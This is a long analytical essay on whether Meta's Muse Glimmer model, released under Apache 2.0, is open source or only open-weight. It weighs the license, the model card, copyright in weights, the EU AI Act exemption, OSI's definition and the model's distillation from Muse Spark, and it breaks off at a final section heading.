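Apache 2.0 does not mention outputs. A laboratory that trains a model on Glimmer's answers could choose any name for the model and sell it, even if it were a derivative work, because the license permits derivative works. The laboratory would then owe recipients a copy of the license and some notices. The argument that such a model "derives from" Glimmer is weak, though, since the model has its own weights.

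Meta would also find it hard to object, because its model card for Glimmer lists generating "high-quality training data for downstream model development" among the intended uses. The laboratory can also copy Glimmer's scores for every possible next word fragment, as Meta did with Muse Spark's, because anyone who has the weights can compute them. If it instead collected the answers from a hosted copy of Glimmer or from Muse Spark, it would have to follow that service's terms.

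### The extra statements in the model card

Glimmer's license is "clean", as Willison called it, but near the end of the model card, Meta lists out-of-scope uses, advises against use by minors and refers to a "Usage Policy". Someone who compares the two may reasonably wonder whether Meta has reintroduced some of its old restrictions.

The card's out-of-scope list has three items, none of which adds a restriction. The first covers uses that break the law, including trade rules, and those uses are illegal regardless of the card. The second covers uses that the Apache license prohibits, but Apache 2.0 doesn't prohibit any use of a work. It only sets conditions on distributing copies and limits the use of trademarks. The equivalent sentence in the Llama 3.3 card referred to uses forbidden by the acceptable use policy and the Llama license. Meta seems to have kept that sentence for Glimmer, replaced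 the license, and removed the reference to a policy. The third item, audio, is a technical limitation.

Meta says it does not intend anyone under 18 to download or use Glimmer, and that anyone who deploys it in a system minors may use is responsible for assessing and reducing the risks. Apache 2.0 grants its rights to any "individual or Legal Entity" and has no age limit, whereas Llama 4's agreement requires licensees to be old enough to give legal consent. A 16-year-old who downloads Glimmer therefore does not breach its license, though laws that protect minors may still restrict what a company can offer them.

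The warning is still useful to Meta because it can count as evidence in a dispute, even though it isn't a term of the license. If a company built a homework helper on Glimmer and the helper harmed a child, the child's lawyers could point out that the company had ignored Meta's warning of the risk. Meta could make the same point if they also sued Meta.

The Usage Policy is the hardest of the three to assess. Meta mentions it in the card's paragraph on responsible use: "Our Usage Policy can be found here [link]." The link leads to USAGE_POLICY.md in Meta's own repository, next to the weights. Interfaze, an AI vendor, preserves the address in its copy of the card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning tools, posted a copy under the same title without the address, so "[link]" looks like a placeholder that Meta forgot to fill in.

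At least one company that hosts models, Baseten, treats the usage policy as a condition. In *Meta AI*, it tells customers that they may use, modify and redistribute Glimmer commercially "subject to its terms and usage policy". Baseten may simply be cautious. It cites no clause in the license that makes the policy binding, and the license has none.

Llama's policy binds users because a clause in the license makes it part of the agreement. Apache 2.0 defines the license as the terms in its Sections 1 through 9, and none of them refers to a separate policy. The card doesn't make the policy part of the license either. Just before the sentence about the policy, Meta says what developers "should" do to test their systems, and just after it, what Meta recommends. At the end of the card, Meta states that it releases all the files under Apache 2.0, without adding that the policy also applies.

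Meta's best argument would be that the policy is a separate contract. Meta owned the weights, so it could offer them on Apache terms plus others, and it published the policy alongside the files. If the policy stated that downloading the model means agreeing to it, Meta could try to enforce it against someone who had read it. Meta would still have to explain why it advertised a license with no such conditions, and courts tend to read an unclear offer against the party that wrote it. It would also have trouble proving agreement, since users can download the weights with a single command without opening the model card.

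So the card's statements are best read as advice, but a company that plans to spend heavily on a use the policy discourages might still ask Meta to confirm in writing that Apache 2.0 is the whole agreement.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

All of this assumes that Meta has a copyright in the weights to license, which it may not. The argument that it does is that people at Meta wrote the training code, selected the data and decided what the model should learn. A compiled program also consists of numbers that no human typed, and copyright protects it because a human wrote the source code. On this view, weights are also a product of human choices, though a more distant one.

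The argument against copyright in the weights is that nobody at Meta chose any of the 29.6 billion numbers, or could have predicted them. American copyright law protects a person's creative expression, not the effort or money that went into a work, so in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) the US Supreme Court refused to protect a telephone directory's alphabetical listings. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work whose only author is a machine cannot be copyrighted. But neither case was about weights, and engineers direct a training run much more closely than Thaler said he had directed his image generator. The comparison with compiled code also has a weakness, because a compiler translates what a programmer wrote, while training extracts patterns from text that mostly came from other people.

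Other countries may reach different answers. Britain's 1988 copyright act included a rule that when a computer-generated work has no human author, whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it counts as the author. EU law separately protects databases that took substantial investment, though it is doubtful that a language model counts as one.

The uncertainty over whether copyright protects the weights has little effect on people who use Glimmer. If it does, the license gives them permission to use the weights, but they must follow its notice rules. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in 2008, a US appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of an open source license can be liable for copyright infringement. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, users didn't need permission to copy them. The patent license would still protect users, because patents don't depend on copyright.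 But Meta could no longer use copyright to require the notices, and it would have difficulty enforcing them as a contract because users never had to agree to anything.

Llama 4 is different because Meta wrote its license as an agreement, and a contract can restrict what people do with material that nobody owns. The leading American case, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), was again about telephone listings. A company sold them on a disc with a license that banned commercial use, and a buyer put them online for profit. The appeals court enforced the license even though it assumed the listings had no copyright. On that reasoning, a company that clicked "I Accept" for Llama 4 would have to respect the ban on using it to run power grids even if nobody owned the weights.

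But in 2022 another federal appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, that Google had broken the site's terms of service by copying its transcriptions. The court held that federal copyright law barred the claim because it was too similar to a copyright claim. A ban on copying Llama might fail for the same reason. The policy's bans on particular uses and the naming rule are more likely to hold up, because they regulate conduct that copyright doesn't cover.

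A contract also binds only the people who made it. Suppose an engineer accepts Llama 4's terms and then gives the files to a friend, who never visits Meta's website. If copyright protects the weights, the friend needs a license to copy them, and the only one available includes Meta's restrictions. If it doesn't, Meta has to show that the friend accepted the contract by using the model, as the contract's preamble provides. That would be difficult if the friend had never seen the agreement. With Glimmer, the friend could use the model lawfully whether or not copyright protects the weights.

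## The case that Muse Glimmer is open source

Davison's phrase "open sourcing the model weights" came from Meta's launch announcement, which Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI* quotes. Meta tied the phrase to the "permissive Apache 2.0 license", which is the best reason for calling Glimmer open source. Whether the license is enough depends on what counts as the source of a language model.

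### Who calls Glimmer open source

Mark Zuckerberg published an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, on the day of the release. He argues that the main danger of very capable AI is that a few companies or governments will control it, and that open source helps prevent this. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "put the technology in everybody's hands". He also argues that open source systems are more secure because more people look for their flaws, and that developers should be free to train models on the outputs of other models.

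Apache 2.0 suits these aims better than any Llama license did. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses prohibited much of the learning from other models that Zuckerberg now defends.

The essay does not mention Glimmer, though. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, found that it uses "open source" 16 times but names no model or license. Zuckerberg wrote only that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, a newsletter post by Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, says Zuckerberg used the term "open-weight" in his own post about Glimmer.

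Hugging Face was less careful and ended the title of its launch article with "open source!" In the article, it greets Meta as the "OGs of open source LLMs" (OG is slang for a pioneer, and an LLM is a large language model). That compliment must refer to Llama, whose licenses OSI had twice rejected. Hugging Face seems to call any model open source if people can download it and build on it, so we can learn little about the new license from its description of Glimmer.

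NVIDIA wrote that Meta "returns to the open source ecosystem" with Glimmer, and in the same sentence called Glimmer an "open-weight" model. Saying that a company takes part in the open source ecosystem is a looser claim than saying that its model is open source. NVIDIA and Hugging Face also both have an interest in the release, since NVIDIA sells the graphics cards that run the model and Hugging Face hosts its files.

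Willison liked the license but wrote that Meta was back in the "open weights game", so someone can approve of the license without calling the model open source. Some journalists used both terms. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) calls the Glimmer models "open-source" in its first sentence.

None of these writers explains why "open source" is the right term. The arguments for the term come from the license's text and from what developers do with models.

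### The license meets OSI's standard

Muse Glimmer is released under Apache 2.0, which OSI has approved as an open source license. Apache 2.0 has none of the terms that OSI objected to in Llama's licenses: the limit on large companies, the list of forbidden uses and the exclusion of EU users. Those objections to calling Llama open source therefore don't apply to Glimmer.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compared Llama 3.2 with the Open Source Definition and found further faults, such as terms that change when a developer builds the model into a product. It concluded that Meta could fix most of them with small changes to the license and no technical work. Glimmer avoids those faults because Meta released it under Apache 2.0 instead of its own license.

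But OSI approves licenses, not the works released under them. A company could release a compiled program, which is machine-readable but hard for programmers to edit, under Apache 2.0 and keep the source code secret. The license covers works in "Source or Object form", which includes compiled code, and doesn't require anyone to supply the source. The program would have an open source license but wouldn't be open source software, because the Open Source Definition also requires the source code.

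According to Lawfare, developers could adjust Llama 3.2's weights but could not retrain the model from scratch without its training data, a problem that a better license could not fix. Meta has not released Glimmer's training data either.

People who call Glimmer open source can reply that weights, unlike a compiled program, are themselves the source. If so, Meta has released the source under an approved license.

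### Weights as the form people modify

Apache 2.0 defines source as "the preferred form for making modifications", and the Open Source Definition has a similar test. Apache 2.0 defines object form as anything produced by mechanically transforming or translating the source.

This wording helps the case for Glimmer because it depends on how people modify software, not on what the file looks like. Machine code fails the test because programmers change a program by editing its source code, but developers who want to change a language model usually start with the weights.

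The tools that companies published for training Glimmer don't require Meta's original training data. Hugging Face released an example that trains the model on a small set of new data to give structured answers about images. NVIDIA offers one program that loads the weights as Meta published them and trains them further, and another for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training favors the ones that score well.

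Meta's descriptions of the files also fit the license's two categories, source form and object form. Its model card lists the full-precision weights for "fine-tuning and research" and the 4-bit versions as optimized for running the model. The 4-bit files look like object form because a program made them by rounding the numbers in the full-precision file. Meta also released the full-precision file, which is the one people modify.

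But people outside Meta may modify the weights only because they have nothing else. One participant in *What does "preferred form" really mean in Open Source?*, a thread on OSI's discussion forum, noted that companies developing a model filter the training data, remove duplicates and compare the resulting models. On this view, the data must be part of the preferred form, because the people who have it choose to modify it.

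In a straw poll reported in the thread, 87% of the 15 voters said a practitioner would prefer to modify the data rather than the weights. A sample that small is weak evidence about developers in general, but the argument about what builders do is still sound without it.

Marcus gives the example of a developer who suspects that a model would be safer if it had never learned from Reddit. Fine-tuning can discourage the model from repeating what it learned there, but to test the suspicion properly, the developer would have to delete the Reddit posts from the training data and train again.

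Someone could object that this would create a new model rather than modify Glimmer, since practically every weight would be different. The objection is only partly convincing, because when a programmer edits source code and recompiles it, much of the machine code may also change, and we still call the result a modified version of the program.

A better reply is that the preferred form depends on the change. A developer who wants Glimmer to learn a company's product names would probably choose the weights even if they had all of Meta's data, because fine-tuning is much cheaper than retraining. A developer who wants to remove the influence of particular texts would choose the data. The license and the definition both assume that one form is preferred for every change, as source code is for an ordinary program.

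The weights can reasonably be called the source for most of the changes that people make to models. Some changes require more than the weights, and people who have both the weights and the training data use both.

### Few people could retrain the model

Even with the data, most developers could not afford to train Glimmer again. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each word fragment in the training text. If Glimmer's 28 billion language weights were trained on 10 trillion fragments (an assumption, not Meta's figure), that would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

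An H100, the data-center card in Hugging Face's guide, might perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, the training would take about 1.2 million card-hours and cost roughly $3 million at $2.50 per card-hour. The light method of fine-tuning needs one H100.

Glimmer would be harder to reproduce than this suggests. Meta trained it to imitate Muse Spark's scores, so anyone repeating the process would need those scores as well as the text. Storing 256 scores per fragment, at two bytes each, would take about 500 terabytes per trillion fragments. The alternative would be to run Muse Spark, but Meta was still withholding that model's weights in August.

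On this argument, the right to change and share the weights is the freedom that matters in practice. NVIDIA's July 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, similarly says that startups, universities and public institutions can use open weights to build on advanced models "without training one from scratch". However, the letter calls such models "open-weight", so it supports the claim of practical benefit but not the use of the term "open source".

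The cost is a weak reason to drop the requirement to publish source. Three million dollars is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a large company or a national laboratory. Few people compile a web browser from its source code either, but all its users benefit when one of those few finds a security hole.

People can also use training data without training a model. Marcus points out that a scientist could check whether the answers to a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, were already in the data. A regulator could look for bias or for instructions relevant to biological weapons. Searching a large dataset takes some computing power, but far less than training a model on it.

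The high cost of training can also support the opposite conclusion. Voss describes a 2024 paper in *Nature* by researchers at Cornell, the Signal Foundation and the AI Now Institute. They argued that a model offering little more than downloadable weights under restrictive terms is better described as closed, because hardly anyone else could train one. This argument applies more to Llama than to Glimmer, whose terms are not restrictive. Even so, a permissive license does little to reduce the advantage of companies that can afford to train models.

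A stronger reason not to require the full training data is that publishing it may be illegal. In a blog post, the Open Source Initiative explained that exceptions in EU copyright law let developers copy protected works to train AI, but not put those works online for others. If open source status required republishing the whole dataset, models trained under these exceptions could never qualify.

That may excuse a company for withholding other people's texts, but it does not turn the weights into source or explain why Meta withheld its own training code. OSI's standard for AI requires detailed information about the data, rather than the data itself, when a developer cannot legally share it.

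### Where EU law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, regulates the providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers of open-source models have lighter duties under the Act, so the EU had to settle what "open source" means for AI models. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

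As a rule of thumb, the guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. With 28 billion weights, Glimmer would pass that threshold after training on about 600 billion tokens, so it almost certainly qualifies.

To get the exemption, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source license that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Recital 102 of the Act, part of its explanatory introduction, says that models released this way should count as highly transparent and open. The exemption does not require the provider to publish the training data or code.

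The European Commission's guidelines list license terms that would disqualify a model as open source. One is a research-only limit, which rules out the first LLaMA license. Another is a requirement to get a separate license if monthly active users exceed a certain number, which closely matches Meta's 700-million-user clause. The table applies the guidelines to Llama 4 and Glimmer.

| What the guidelines require | Llama 4 | Muse Glimmer |
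|---|---|---|
| Free access for anyone, without unfair discrimination | Fails: no license for people and companies based in the EU | Met |
| No limits based on number of users | Fails: 700-million-user clause | Met |
| Use for any purpose, apart from proportionate safety limits | Doubtful: long list of forbidden uses | Met: no forbidden uses |
| Freedom to modify the model | Allowed, but with a rule on naming new models | Met |
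| Freedom to distribute modified versions on other terms | Doubtful: Meta's agreement must go with the model | Met, if notices stay in place |
| No payment, and no personal data collected except for security | Doubtful: official downloads ask for contact details | Met: no payment and no form |
| Public weights and information about architecture and use | Mostly met, though behind a form | Met |

Llama 4 therefore does not qualify for the exemption, even on a generous reading of its use policy. Excluding EU users conflicts especially with the exemption's aim of encouraging growth in the EU economy, which is part of why it exists.

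Llama's download form could also count against it, because the guidelines treat a demand for personal data as a kind of payment unless the provider uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from it. Meta could argue that it collects names to prevent misuse, but it would have to show that it does nothing else with them.

The European Commission is more lenient about use restrictions than OSI, whose definition allows none. The Commission accepts specific safety terms that prevent uses with a significant risk to the public, as long as the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. If Meta added a narrow ban on weapons research to an otherwise permissive license, the model might meet the Commission's criteria for open source but not OSI's.

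Apache 2.0 needs no such allowance. It permits the release of modified versions under closed terms, but this does not prevent the exemption from applying, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted in its summary of the guidelines.

Whatever its license, the model does not qualify for the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers of these models have extra safety duties even if the models are open source. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would not have qualified for the exemption even under Apache 2.0.

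A model with Glimmer's 28 billion language weights would have to train on about 60 trillion word fragments to reach the threshold. That estimate omits the computing Muse Spark did to score the training text, some of which may also count toward the threshold. Meta says in the model card that Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark and falls outside the company's own definition of "Frontier AI". The exemption probably applies to Glimmer, but confirming that would require Meta's training records.

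The exemption is the best official support for calling Glimmer open source. EU lawmakers accepted that an open license and published weights can be enough, at least for deciding a provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission also concedes that a model released this way may reveal little about its training data.

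### What an exempt provider still owes

Under the exemption, a provider does not have to write technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU if the provider is based elsewhere. Two other duties remain because an open license does not show what data the provider used or whether it respected copyright.

One duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Copyright owners may reserve their rights to keep their works out of commercial text and data mining, and the provider has to identify and respect those reservations. Meta would have this duty for Glimmer even though it gives the model away.

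The provider must also publish a summary of its training content. The single sentence about training data in Glimmer's model card would not be enough on its own. In its template for these summaries, the Commission asks for much more detail, including the large public datasets a provider used and the websites it copied the most content from.

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following an official code of practice, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign it. The European Commission expects companies that do not sign to prove compliance in other ways, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

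Most companies that fine-tune Glimmer don't take on a provider's duties. In general, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as training the original did. Under the earlier assumption about Glimmer's training, that would be about 400,000 H100 hours. A company above that threshold would have duties only for its own changes and the data it added. If it sold the result under a closed license, it could not claim the open source exemption.

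In April 2026, the European Commission still described the exemption on its website. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission had proposed in November 2025, dealt mainly with high-risk AI systems and proposed no change to the exemption. The main change in 2026 was in enforcement. On August 2, eight days before Meta released Glimmer, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

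Because the exemption saves companies work, it gives them a reason to call their models open source. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) criticizes appeals to "democratization" and "innovation" to win such exemptions, and argues that being open source does not by itself make a model legal or ethical. The EU's exemption is less generous than that criticism might suggest, since it keeps the copyright duties and excludes the riskiest models. For Glimmer, it would save Meta little beyond some paperwork, part of which the company has already done in its model card and technical report.

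## The case that Muse Glimmer is only open-weight

Apache 2.0 lets anyone study, change and share the files Meta published with Glimmer, but it doesn't cover the training data and training code, which Meta did not release. That is the main reason for calling the model open-weight rather than open source. Campus Technology's *Meta Releases Muse Glimmer, an Open-Weight AI Model* makes the same distinction between a model people can download and one they could also reproduce.

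### What OSI requires of an AI system

OSI consulted developers and researchers and concluded that modifying an AI system takes more than source code. It then published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024.

OSI's definition starts from four freedoms taken from the free software movement. People must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. Glimmer's license permits all four. But OSI adds that people can exercise them only if they have the preferred form for modifying the system, which must include data information, code and parameters.

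Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, and explain where it came from and how it was selected, labeled and filtered. The developer must also list all public data and all data available from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to find it.

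Code means the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the programs that processed the data and the settings used in training. Parameters are the weights and similar values. All of this must come under licenses or terms that OSI approves.

Meta claims to be "open sourcing the model weights", but OSI's definition requires "Open Source weights" to include the data information and code used to derive them. By that standard, weights alone can't be open source, even under Apache 2.0.

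OSI is less clear about whether developers must supply the data itself. The definition requires only information about the data, but in a separate explanation OSI counts "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form. A developer who links to a public dataset meets the definition as written, but may fall short of the broader description if the dataset later disappears from the web.

### Testing Glimmer against the definition

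Glimmer does well on parameters because its full-precision weights are released under an OSI-approved license. The code for running the model is also public. Hugging Face supported Glimmer from the first day in its open source library, Transformers. Meta notes in the model card that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, added support on August 10.

Meta released no training code, but its technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, explains the order of the training stages and some of the choices within them. For example, Meta saved 84 copies of the model over the last 5% of the first stage, one every 200 steps, and averaged four of them to get the starting point for the next stage. It released none of the 84, but this doesn't count as a failure because OSI mentions such intermediate copies only as something a developer might include.

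Meta also gives no figures for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. It says only that the rate was lower in the middle stages than at its peak in the first. It doesn't say how much text Glimmer was trained on either, but in tests to choose a design, it trained models of Glimmer's type on 550 word fragments per weight. At that ratio, Glimmer's 28 billion language weights would imply about 15 trillion fragments, and the earlier $3 million estimate for retraining, which assumed 10 trillion, would rise to about $4.6 million. A competent engineer could make estimates like this one, but the training code would give the actual values.

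Meta says even less about the training data. Its model card describes the data in one sentence, which names only broad sources, such as public data and Meta's own products, and adds that outside vendors and Meta's staff "curated and enriched" the material. In the technical report, Meta instead sorts the data by subject into web documents, code, science and mathematics, multilingual text, and images. Neither document gives proportions or names a dataset. NVIDIA's own card for the model lists the sizes of the text and image data and the collection method as "Undisclosed".

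The technical report has more detail on data that Meta generated itself. To train the model as a personal assistant, Meta invented people, gave each one 10 to 14 contacts, and filled mock email, calendar and messaging apps with weeks of their correspondence. The report explains how Meta randomly chose their ages and personality scores, and includes a shortened training record in which a user asks about the weather. But Meta didn't release the records themselves or the programs that made them. It based some of the invented people on passages of real text, and the report identifies the origin of these passages only as "various sources".

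Meta describes the training data for Muse Glimmer's tokenizer, the component that splits text into fragments, more fully than the data for the model itself. It reused the tokenizer from Llama 4 and reports that the tokenizer's training text was 35% code, 35% multilingual, 15% mathematics and 15% English. It gives no such breakdown for Glimmer's own training text.

These gaps limit what other people can check. Meta reports that Glimmer solved 76% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming problems, and says the company removed test material from the training data. If some solutions remained, the score would overstate the model's ability. Outsiders can rerun the test, but they can't search the training data for those solutions.

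The table sets Glimmer against each of OSI's demands.

| OSI's demand | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on OSI-approved terms | Met | Meta's model card: full-precision weights under Apache 2.0 |
| Code to run the model | Met | Hugging Face's Transformers library |
| Code used to train the model | Unmet | Absent from the released items in *Muse Glimmer 30B* |
| Code used to process and filter data | Unmet | *Muse Glimmer 30B* names the methods but supplies no code |
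| Training settings | Unmet | *Muse Glimmer 30B* gives some, but not the learning rate |
| Code used for testing | Unmet | *Muse Glimmer 30B*: Meta used internal software for some tests |
| Complete description of training data | Unmet | One sentence in Meta's model card, one paragraph in the technical report |
| List of public training data | Unmet | NVIDIA's card: dataset names undisclosed |
| List of data obtainable from third parties | Unmet | Meta's model card mentions such data but names no supplier |
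| Data information on OSI-approved terms | Unclear | Meta's license statements cover the model files, not the technical report |

Glimmer does not meet OSI's definition, which requires all of the elements, and it fails on too many of them to blame a strict reading of one clause. Meta could correct most of these failures without publishing any data. Copyright and privacy law may explain why Meta doesn't publish people's Facebook posts, but not why it doesn't list the public datasets it used.

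Meta is no more secretive than most companies that release weights. In *Muse Glimmer: Benchmarks and Analysis*, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the model 44 on its openness index, level with DeepSeek V4 Flash and ahead of most open models. Glimmer also scored higher than Llama 4 Maverick, which Artificial Analysis attributed to Glimmer's freer license and Meta's fuller account of its methods. Most models that people call open would also fail OSI's test.

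### The EU training-data summary

Meta published a summary of Glimmer's training data for the EU, as the AI Act requires even of exempt providers. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists it among the 80 such documents the lab has found. The lab gave Glimmer's summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, on a scale from A+ to F.

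*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) says these summaries are meant to help people exercise their rights, particularly in copyright and data protection. A photographer, for example, should be able to learn enough from a summary to decide whether to object.

The summaries for Muse Spark and Muse Image, Meta's image generator, earned the same two grades as Glimmer's. The official template asks for a list of large public datasets, but Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark names none. Meta answered that it used a mix of public and licensed data and information from its products, including public posts from Instagram and Facebook. Asked which websites its crawlers had copied most from, Meta referred readers to a web page about the crawlers.

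The AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) breaks down Meta's transparency grade by type of data. Meta scored 86% for user data, because it answered most of those questions directly, but 32% for public data sources and 16% for synthetic data.

Meta also used one sentence in the Spark summary to describe the text, the images and video, and the audio. The same sentence appears in its Muse Image summary and in Glimmer's model card. It is evidently standard wording, so it provides little information about what went into Glimmer in particular.

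Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose weights are not public, has the same two grades as Glimmer in the AI Accountability Lab's tracker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also closed, has a slightly better grade for transparency. Judging by these summaries, people who download Glimmer learn no more about its training data than customers of a closed model learn about that model's.

### Rebuilding Glimmer would take its teacher

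Even with the text and the code, a developer could not repeat what Meta did, because Glimmer learned by imitating Muse Spark. At each point in the training text, Muse Spark gave every possible next fragment *i* a probability *pᵢ*, and Glimmer gave it a probability *qᵢ*. Training reduced a measure of their disagreement called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. Keeping only the top 256 of about 202,000 scores distorts the result slightly, so Meta used the text alone at the end of the stage.

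Meta recorded the scores during Muse Spark's own pre-training, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, so Glimmer learned to imitate a long series of unfinished versions of Muse Spark. Later, Meta collected Muse Spark's solutions to reasoning and tool-use problems at different points in each of several reinforcement learning runs, and kept those that scored above a threshold. Meta has published neither the scores nor the solutions.

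Meta's release of the Muse Spark Open weights in October 2026 closes part of this gap. Anyone can now use the model to score a smaller model's answers, as Meta did in a later stage of Glimmer's training. They can also use the finished model to score a new collection of text. They wouldn't need to recover the unfinished versions, because OSI asks only for a "substantially equivalent" system.

The released model may not match the original teacher closely, though. Campus Technology reported that Zuckerberg promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in August, but Meta mentions version 1.0 in Glimmer's model card. Cost is a bigger obstacle. Scoring text takes about two operations per weight for each fragment. If all 816 billion weights of Muse Spark Open took part, scoring 15 trillion fragments would need about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly ten times as many as training Glimmer itself. At the prices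 used earlier, that would cost more than $40 million, though a design that uses only some of its weights for each fragment would cost less. Muse Spark Open is also under Meta's custom Muse Model License, so a developer who rebuilt Glimmer this way would have to accept terms that Glimmer's own users avoid.

The October release also doesn't supply the missing data, and distillation makes that problem worse. According to Meta's summary, Muse Spark was trained on Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's conversations with it. That data shaped the scores Glimmer was trained to imitate, so a complete list of Glimmer's own training texts would omit some of the texts that influenced it. OSI's definition does not mention distillation, so it is unclear whether a developer must also describe the teacher model's data. The developer probably should, if the description is meant to let other people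 understand how the model came to behave as it does.

### Critics of the definition

OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network for organizations that manage open source software, summarized criticisms of OSI's definition from both sides in a set of slides. Some critics think the definition asks for too little data. The Free Software Foundation considered an application trained on personal medical records, which nobody should publish. It would call the application nonfree, although using it might be ethically excusable. Under OSI's definition, the same application could be open source if its developer described the records thoroughly and released the rest.

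Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy did not yet know whether respecting users' rights means training only on publicly available data, and he expected a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

All Things Open, a website about open source, defends OSI's compromise by arguing that a good description of the sources and methods lets people reproduce a system without breaking the law. That is partly true. Two teams that follow the same description of a web crawl will collect different pages because the web changes, and nobody can search a description for a benchmark answer or a private phone number. But requiring the data itself would rule out most medical models, among others.

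Others think OSI asks for too much. They argue that developers can modify a model without its training or data-processing code, as they have done with thousands of versions of Llama. They also point out that none of the leading commercial releases meets OSI's definition.

The thousands of modified Llama models are good evidence that weights are enough for many modifications, but not that they are enough for studying a model, which OSI lists as a separate freedom. The second point is mainly a practical worry that if no major company can or will meet a standard, companies may go on using "open source" in their own way, as Meta has. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness*, which views the definition favorably, notes that applying it will require a process for checking individual systems as well as licenses.

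Whichever of these critics is right about the details, Glimmer fails OSI's definition and would fail a stricter one. It would still fail if OSI dropped only the requirement for training code, because Meta hasn't described the data properly either. To count Glimmer as open source AI, OSI would have to drop both requirements and accept weights under an open license, much as the EU does for its exemption.

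### What a full release looks like

Some developers do publish their data and code. In March 2025, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released a version of its language model OLMo 2 with 32 billion weights, slightly more than Glimmer has. Along with the weights, it published the training datasets, the training code and many intermediate copies of the model. When OSI tested its draft definition on existing models in 2024, the first OLMo passed and Llama 2 did not.

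The institute then built OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data that match parts of the model's answer word for word. A user who suspects that the model is repeating a false claim can see which passages the claim may have come from. Nobody outside Meta could build this tool for Glimmer. Meta has itself benefited from this openness. *Muse Glimmer 30B* cites the OLMo 2 paper as part of the research behind Meta's decision to average several copies of the model.

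OLMo 2 was trained on far less text than Glimmer probably was, but full release is possible at a larger scale too. The 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, which Swiss public universities released in 2025, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its developers published the weights under Apache 2.0, along with the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. The AI Accountability Lab graded Apertus's EU summary A for transparency and A+ for usefulness.

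Public and nonprofit institutes can release this material more easily than Meta could, because they have no social network users' posts to protect and don't lose sales when a competitor copies their methods. Those are reasons for Meta to withhold the material, but they don't make Glimmer any easier for its users to study.

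## Why Engadget put "open source" in quotation marks

Steve Dent covered the release of Muse Glimmer on August 10, 2026 in Engadget's *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*. The article puts "open source" in quotation marks in the headline and the first sentence, but doesn't explain the marks or mention Apache 2.0.

Any explanation of the motive is therefore an inference. Editors often write headlines, so the choice may not have been Dent's. Quotation marks can show that words belong to someone else, warn that they may be inaccurate, or introduce a technical term. The rest of the article and Engadget's earlier coverage offer some clues about which applies here.

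### Meta's own words

The simplest explanation is that Dent was quoting Meta. He ends the first sentence with "the company announced today", which attributes the whole description to Meta. He uses quotation marks five more times, each time around Meta's or Zuckerberg's words. Two of these quotations are the short phrases "strong success rates" and "weights", which both appear in the launch announcement that IT-Online reprinted almost in full.

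The phrase "open source" matches Meta's wording less closely. In that reprint, Meta uses the exact phrase only for the developer community. It describes the Glimmer release as "open sourcing the model weights" and as "open weights". Zuckerberg likewise wrote of "opening the weights" in a post that Campus Technology quotes. Meta did call the model "open-source" in its technical report, but the report came eleven weeks too late for Dent to quote. So he either turned Meta's verb into an adjective or borrowed the phrase from the essay that Meta published the same day, in which Zuckerberg writes about open source models in general.

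Near the end of the article, Dent drops the quotation marks and writes that Glimmer looks like an effort to take Meta's AI in "a more open-source direction". He probably would have avoided the phrase there if he thought it was plainly false. But "more" makes this a weaker claim, since Glimmer can be more open than the closed Muse Spark without being open source.

Quoting a company's label also lets a writer avoid endorsing it. Engadget had called Llama open source without quotation marks, and Dent could have done the same, so attribution alone doesn't explain why he was more careful this time.

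### Only the weights

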